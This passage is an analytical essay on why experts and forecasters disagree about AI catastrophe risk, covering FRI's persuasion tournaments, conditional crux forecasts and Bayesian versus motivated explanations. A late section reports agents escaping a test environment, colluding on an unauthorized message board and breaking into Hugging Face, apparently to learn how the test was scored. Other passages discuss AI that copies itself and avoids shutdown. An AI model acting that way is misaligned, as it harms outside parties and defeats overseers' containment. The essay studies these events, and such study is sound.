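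Order can also affect beliefs because people remember some positions in a list better than others. Little and Nunnari reduced this risk by always putting the endorsement or the assignment first or last, the positions people usually remember best. Party endorsements produced no order effect in a similar design, which also makes a general memory effect less likely.

They conclude that motivated reasoning about politics may be less common than many researchers think, and may affect people mainly when they are arguing. This would make it more of a problem for activists and politicians than for most voters. The experiment also separates motives from values, because the participants who argued for a proposition had no more reason than their opponents to want it to pass. They came to different conclusions because the experimenters had given them different sides to defend.

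## The disagreement about AI risk

Little and Nunnari could assign people a side to argue for, but people in the dispute over whether AI will cause a catastrophe have already chosen their sides, and some have built careers on them. Researchers have therefore had to bring the two sides together, ask for their credences and see how discussion affects those credences.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar puts the number of forecasters at 169. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group changed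 the other's estimates much.

Some readers thought the participants were poorly chosen and had too short a discussion. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb those arguments while also working on a dozen other questions. FRI then ran a smaller and more intensive project, partly to test these objections.

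### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate about AI among 22 people in April and May 2023. (A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.) The eleven "sceptics" had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. To find the concerned group, the organizers started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. They chose people who disagreed strongly and explained themselves well, so neither group represents any wider population.

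The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
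| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The final medians are Petra's and Felix's priors, and their odds differ by a factor of 208, down from 333 at the start. In log odds, the gap between the medians shrank by about 8% over the eight weeks, and even that may not have been due to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

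The last row of the table covers extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. Here the groups nearly agree about the total and disagree about the timing. The concerned group put almost all of its probability before 2100. The sceptics put 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% in the eight centuries after that. (These are separate medians, so they don't add up to 30%.)

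Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, and each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument when they summarized the concerned case. That argument was that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

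Failure to converge is also normal in projects of this kind, which researchers call adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews with 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects between them. The projects usually led to a better understanding of the problem but no clear winner.

### Questions that might have settled it

The organizers also wanted to find cruxes, events that would change people's minds if they did or didn't happen by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organizers used these answers to work out how likely each person would think a catastrophe was if the event didn't happen.

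One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5%, and if they didn't, down to 19.4%. Blake would hardly move either way. Both accept the test, but only Blake should expect it to bring them closer on average. Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that testers would find the abilities, and on that estimate the average gap after the test is the same as the gap before it, as the rule of reflection requires. Blake put the chance at only 15%, so Blake should expect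 the gap to shrink by nearly two points.

The groups' median answers also show how much weight they gave to different events. The ratio in this table is the odds of catastrophe if the event happens, divided by the odds if it doesn't. The ratios are rough because the medians may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk if yes, if no | Ratio | Sceptics: risk if yes, if no | Ratio |
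|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 22.8% | 1.1 | 1.0%, 0.10% | 10 |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 17.8% | 2.0 | 0.20%, 0.12% | 1.7 |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6%, 32.4% | 0.13 | 0.10%, 0.10% | 1 |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 28%, 16.7% | 1.9 | 1.0%, 0.02% | 50 |
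| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20%, 23.8% | 0.8 | 0.12%, 0.10% | 1.2 |

If a developer tried to disable a power-seeking system, both groups would roughly double their odds. Like Petra and Felix, they give the event the same weight but start from different odds. They also disagree about how much weight to give the finding by METR. The typical sceptic would become ten times as worried, while the typical concerned participant would hardly react. Some concerned participants thought such a finding would show that testing worked, and others thought it would mean dangerous AI was closer than expected.

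The two groups were similarly divided over explosive economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. If it did, ten of the 22 would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely and four would not change their minds. Some would take such growth as evidence that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. Both opinions had supporters in both groups, so people's views on what such growth would mean did not simply follow from their side in the main dispute.

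Answers about hypothetical events are unreliable. The organizers asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour.

### Priors, arguments and trust

The participants' explanations match several of the mechanisms by which Bayesians can go on disagreeing. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary for AI to kill everyone or for people to survive alongside something cleverer than they are. The two starting points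 give different priors, as do the side and the volume of the factory's cubes, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

A concerned participant under the alias Teshi described a related difference. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If four things must go wrong and each has a 20% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.16%. If four things must go right and each has a 95% chance on the same condition, the risk is about 19%. The probabilities for each step are invented and none looks extreme, but the resulting risks are close to the groups' real medians.

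The groups also disagreed about how much a long theoretical argument should count, which is a disagreement about likelihoods. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 90% chance that people could construct a persuasive argument for catastrophe if catastrophe were coming. A sceptic who remembers many failed prophecies may think there is an 80% chance that they could do so even if it were not. The argument's likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1 for the sceptic, but 3 for someone who puts the second probability at 30%.

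It isn't clear that the concerned group trusts long arguments in general. One commenter on FRI's summary suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, while their opponents can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether the same people would differ in this way on other subjects.

Trust shows up most clearly in the rows about other people's opinions. If the five safety researchers changed their minds, the concerned group would become much less worried, but the median sceptic's view would not change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become worried. Participants probably did not mean that they would copy their peers, since a person may reasonably think that people who reason well would change their minds by 2030 only if they had seen something convincing. But each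 group expected this far more of its own side than of the other. Such distrust can make a disagreement last, as in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, where people discount results from colleagues whose opinions are far from their own.

Rosenberg and colleagues say that beliefs about AI risk may also depend partly on worldviews that people find hard to put into words, or on "potentially non-epistemic factors", and cite research on motivated reasoning. They also noticed that sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, so personality may play a part.

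### Arguments in public

Other people who argue about AI seem to disagree about similar things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to analyse interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. The models broke each speaker's argument into premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and value judgements. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

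The analysis covered 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly over causes and forecasts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

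The method can also detect differences of value. Values and definitions mattered much more when the podcast's guests discussed AI companions than when they discussed extinction. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes such companions, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepted the measurements but questioned whether a relationship with an artificial partner is the kind of good they were supposed to measure. Because the method can detect such disputes, the fact that it found few about extinction is evidence that they are uncommon there.

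However, speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual claims, and the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues also analysed what people said, which may differ from what led them to their opinions. Someone who believed the risk was low because that belief suited them would still talk about causes and forecasts.

A study of a March 2026 event at Harvard shows how the arguments affect people who are newer to them. Nate Soares, one of the five safety researchers named in FRI's question, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then gave counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event to a question about extinction or a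 similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed AI largely unimpeded.

| How much they already knew | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what we would expect of Bayesians, since someone who has already taken an argument into account should not count it again. People's initial estimates did not significantly predict who would revise them, so there is no sign that worried people became more worried and the rest less worried.

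The study cannot show much more than that, because Soares was both the speaker and one of the two authors, people chose to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and some may have given the answer that seemed expected. The two experts whose answers went down may have been persuaded by Kestin's counterarguments, or may just have been undecided between two boxes on the form.

### What has become of the forecasts

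AI has changed so much since 2022 and 2023 that forecasts from those years are now best read as a record of what people believed then. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 check found that both groups had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI test results that then occurred.

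Those misses should weaken people's confidence that AI will develop slowly. They are weaker evidence about who is right about catastrophe, partly because both groups erred in the same direction and partly because even the sceptics of 2023 expected very powerful AI this century.

The row on mathematics in the earlier table is another example. FRI's question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900 and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. The sceptics had put the probability of an achievement of this kind at 20%, and the concerned group had put it at 10%. Neither group had expected it to change their estimate of the risk by much. Someone who now says "AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and I still think the risk is about one in a thousand" may be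 responding as they said in 2023 they would.

Forecasts of when AI will overtake people have moved further. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics.

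The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, also moved its forecasts earlier that month in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

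The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast in late November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an earlier debate in which Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy, while Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed about how to interpret AI's uneven abilities, including whether acting independently is a much harder problem than specialized skills. Erdil's earlier and later forecasts are for different outcomes, so they don't show exactly how far Erdil has moved, but there is no sign in them that Erdil and Patel moved in opposite directions.

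Shorter timelines could matter a great deal to a sceptic. The typical sceptic in FRI's project thought AI would replace humans as the main force in the world around 2450, and put most of the danger after 2100. If a sceptic who thought the danger came from AI's power, not from the date, became convinced that this would happen by 2050, they would have to move a large part of the 30% into this century.

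### One break-in, several readings

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

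Some of the first commentators were fairly calm. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denied that the agent had gone rogue. He said it had done what it was asked and had cheated to do it. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the intrusion had reached four accounts and that researchers considered it noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

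A month later, Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, told a much more alarming story of three secret "civilizations" of AI agents, each rising from the ruins of the one before, with the third taking over part of OpenAI. Two days afterwards, Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to Patel's language, quoting the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies needed far better testing and containment.

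These people did not all have the same evidence. Woodward and Constantin's researchers commented in July, before OpenAI and METR published their long reports. Patel and Marcus make a better comparison because both wrote after the reports came out. But none of these articles gives its author's credence in catastrophe before and after the break-in, so we can't tell whether the news widened their disagreement. The commentators also don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists, since a person can dislike Patel's wording and still be very worried about AI.

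Their readings do show how careful people could disagree about the event, much as Ida and Paul disagreed about the contained accident. Someone who blames poor containment would expect careless testing to lead to such a break-in whether or not advanced AI will be dangerous, and so should learn little from it about the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks that capable, persistent agents tend to override limits should expect worse as those agents improve.

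People can interpret even Woodward's reassurance in opposite ways. A person who fears that AI will turn malicious can take comfort that the agent was only trying to complete its task. But the concerned participants in FRI's project had argued that an AI could do enormous harm without malice, as a side effect of pursuing an ordinary goal. To them, an agent that breaks into another company to complete a test is a small example of what they predicted.

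Sceptics and concerned people would still be far apart if they agreed about the facts. FRI's question about developers disabling their own systems listed hacking as a kind of power-seeking. If both treated the break-in as equivalent to that event, the medians suggest that a sceptic should go from about 0.12% to 0.20% and a concerned person from about 18% to 30%. The sceptic's change is so small that, like Petra, they would seem to have ignored the news.

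### What persistence shows about its cause

It is tempting to treat the survival of the disagreement through all this as a sign that the two sides want different things. We can use Bayes' rule to check how strong a sign it is. Suppose that an observer gives 50% to the hypothesis that a disagreement comes from different values and 50% to Bayesian causes, such as different priors, likelihoods and trust. The observer thinks that a gap has a 95% chance of lasting if values cause it, and a 90% chance if the causes are Bayesian. After learning that it has lasted, the observer's credence in the first hypothesis should be

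(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51

so it rises from 50% to 51%. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either probability. Real disagreements can also have both kinds of cause at once.

For FRI's project, though, about 90% is easy to defend. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that participants started with different priors and learned little new about the future of AI from reading and discussion. The questions they argued over would mostly stay open until 2030. The organizers had also chosen sceptics from people who gave a very low risk in the 2022 tournament, which excluded anyone whom that tournament had already convinced. The two sides would probably have kept disagreeing through the eight weeks whatever the cause of their disagreement.

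The observer could infer much more from a persistent disagreement if Bayesian causes seldom produced one. If they left a gap only 10% of the time, the same calculation would give a probability of about 90% that values were the cause. A rate that low might be realistic if both sides had seen a great deal of evidence that could identify the truth, had agreed beforehand what it would mean, and trusted the people who collected it. Two people who still disagreed about a coin's bias after watching it land ten thousand times would meet these conditions, but people who disagree about an event that can happen only once, and hasn't happened yet, are far from meeting them.

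The ratio could also fall below 1. Guess and Coppock found that people on both sides of political questions usually moved in the direction of the evidence. If people often accept unwelcome facts, a gap caused by different values might have less than a 90% chance of lasting, and a lasting gap would then be slight evidence against values as the cause.

FRI's conditional forecasts offer a better test of motivated reasoning, because participants wrote down how they would respond to particular events before knowing whether they would happen. If people later made the forecast changes that suited them and refused the ones that didn't, this would be evidence of motivated reasoning. Simply failing to follow the forecasts would be weaker evidence. Some concerned participants had not expected new policies to affect their estimates much, but then lowered those estimates because of political interest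 in AI. They may only have predicted their own reactions badly.

### The case for values and interests

There are still good reasons to think that motives play some part. Another commenter on FRI's summary argued that the two sides have unequal stakes. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, and trying to save the world can give life a great deal of meaning. A superforecaster would lose very little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. People who build AI have their own reasons to prefer a low estimate, and Kestin and Soares mention that choosing such a career could bias researchers' estimates downwards.

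Companies have interests too. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the panic over the break-in arose because commentators were ready to accept the industry's stories about how powerful its agents are. In Higgins's account, the agents were poorly restricted and followed a logical route to an outside server. An AI company may well gain from seeming to own something formidable, but it may also lose from seeming unable to control it, so its interests don't clearly favor one version of events.

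Small motives could produce a large gap. If the effect of wishes in Thaler's experiment accumulated across messages, two people who began with the same odds and wanted opposite answers would have odds that differed by a factor of 208 after about fifteen messages. Anyone who follows the debate about AI will see more than fifteen messages in a week. Nobody will score a forecast for 2100 for a long time, so a wishful forecaster would get little correction. FRI also recruited people to speak for one side or the other, and Little and Nunnari's results suggest that having a side to defend brings out motivated reasoning.

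Several facts count against motives as the main explanation. Every concerned participant who changed an estimate lowered it, which we would not expect of people who needed the danger to be great. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes within a thousand years, so they were not simply refusing to believe that AI could do serious harm, although a distant disaster may be easier to accept than a near one. A person's wishes also often conflict. A safety researcher's career depends on the risk, but the researcher usually also hopes to live to old age.

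The two sides seem to differ less in their values, in the stricter sense of what people care about and how they weigh errors, than their risk estimates suggest. One sceptic in FRI's project called a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. At Harvard, 93% of the matched audience agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though 43% of them put the risk below 40%. Like Mara and Ines with their orchards, these people would take the same precaution for different reasons.

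Values probably influence what people say in public. Patel and Marcus might think catastrophe equally likely and still disagree about whether to call a group of agents a civilization, if one is more afraid of complacency and the other of hype. As with the two toxicologists, asking each for a probability would show how much of their disagreement was about facts. To measure how motives affect the factual part, an experimenter could follow Little and Nunnari's method and assign newcomers a side either before or after they read the METR report.
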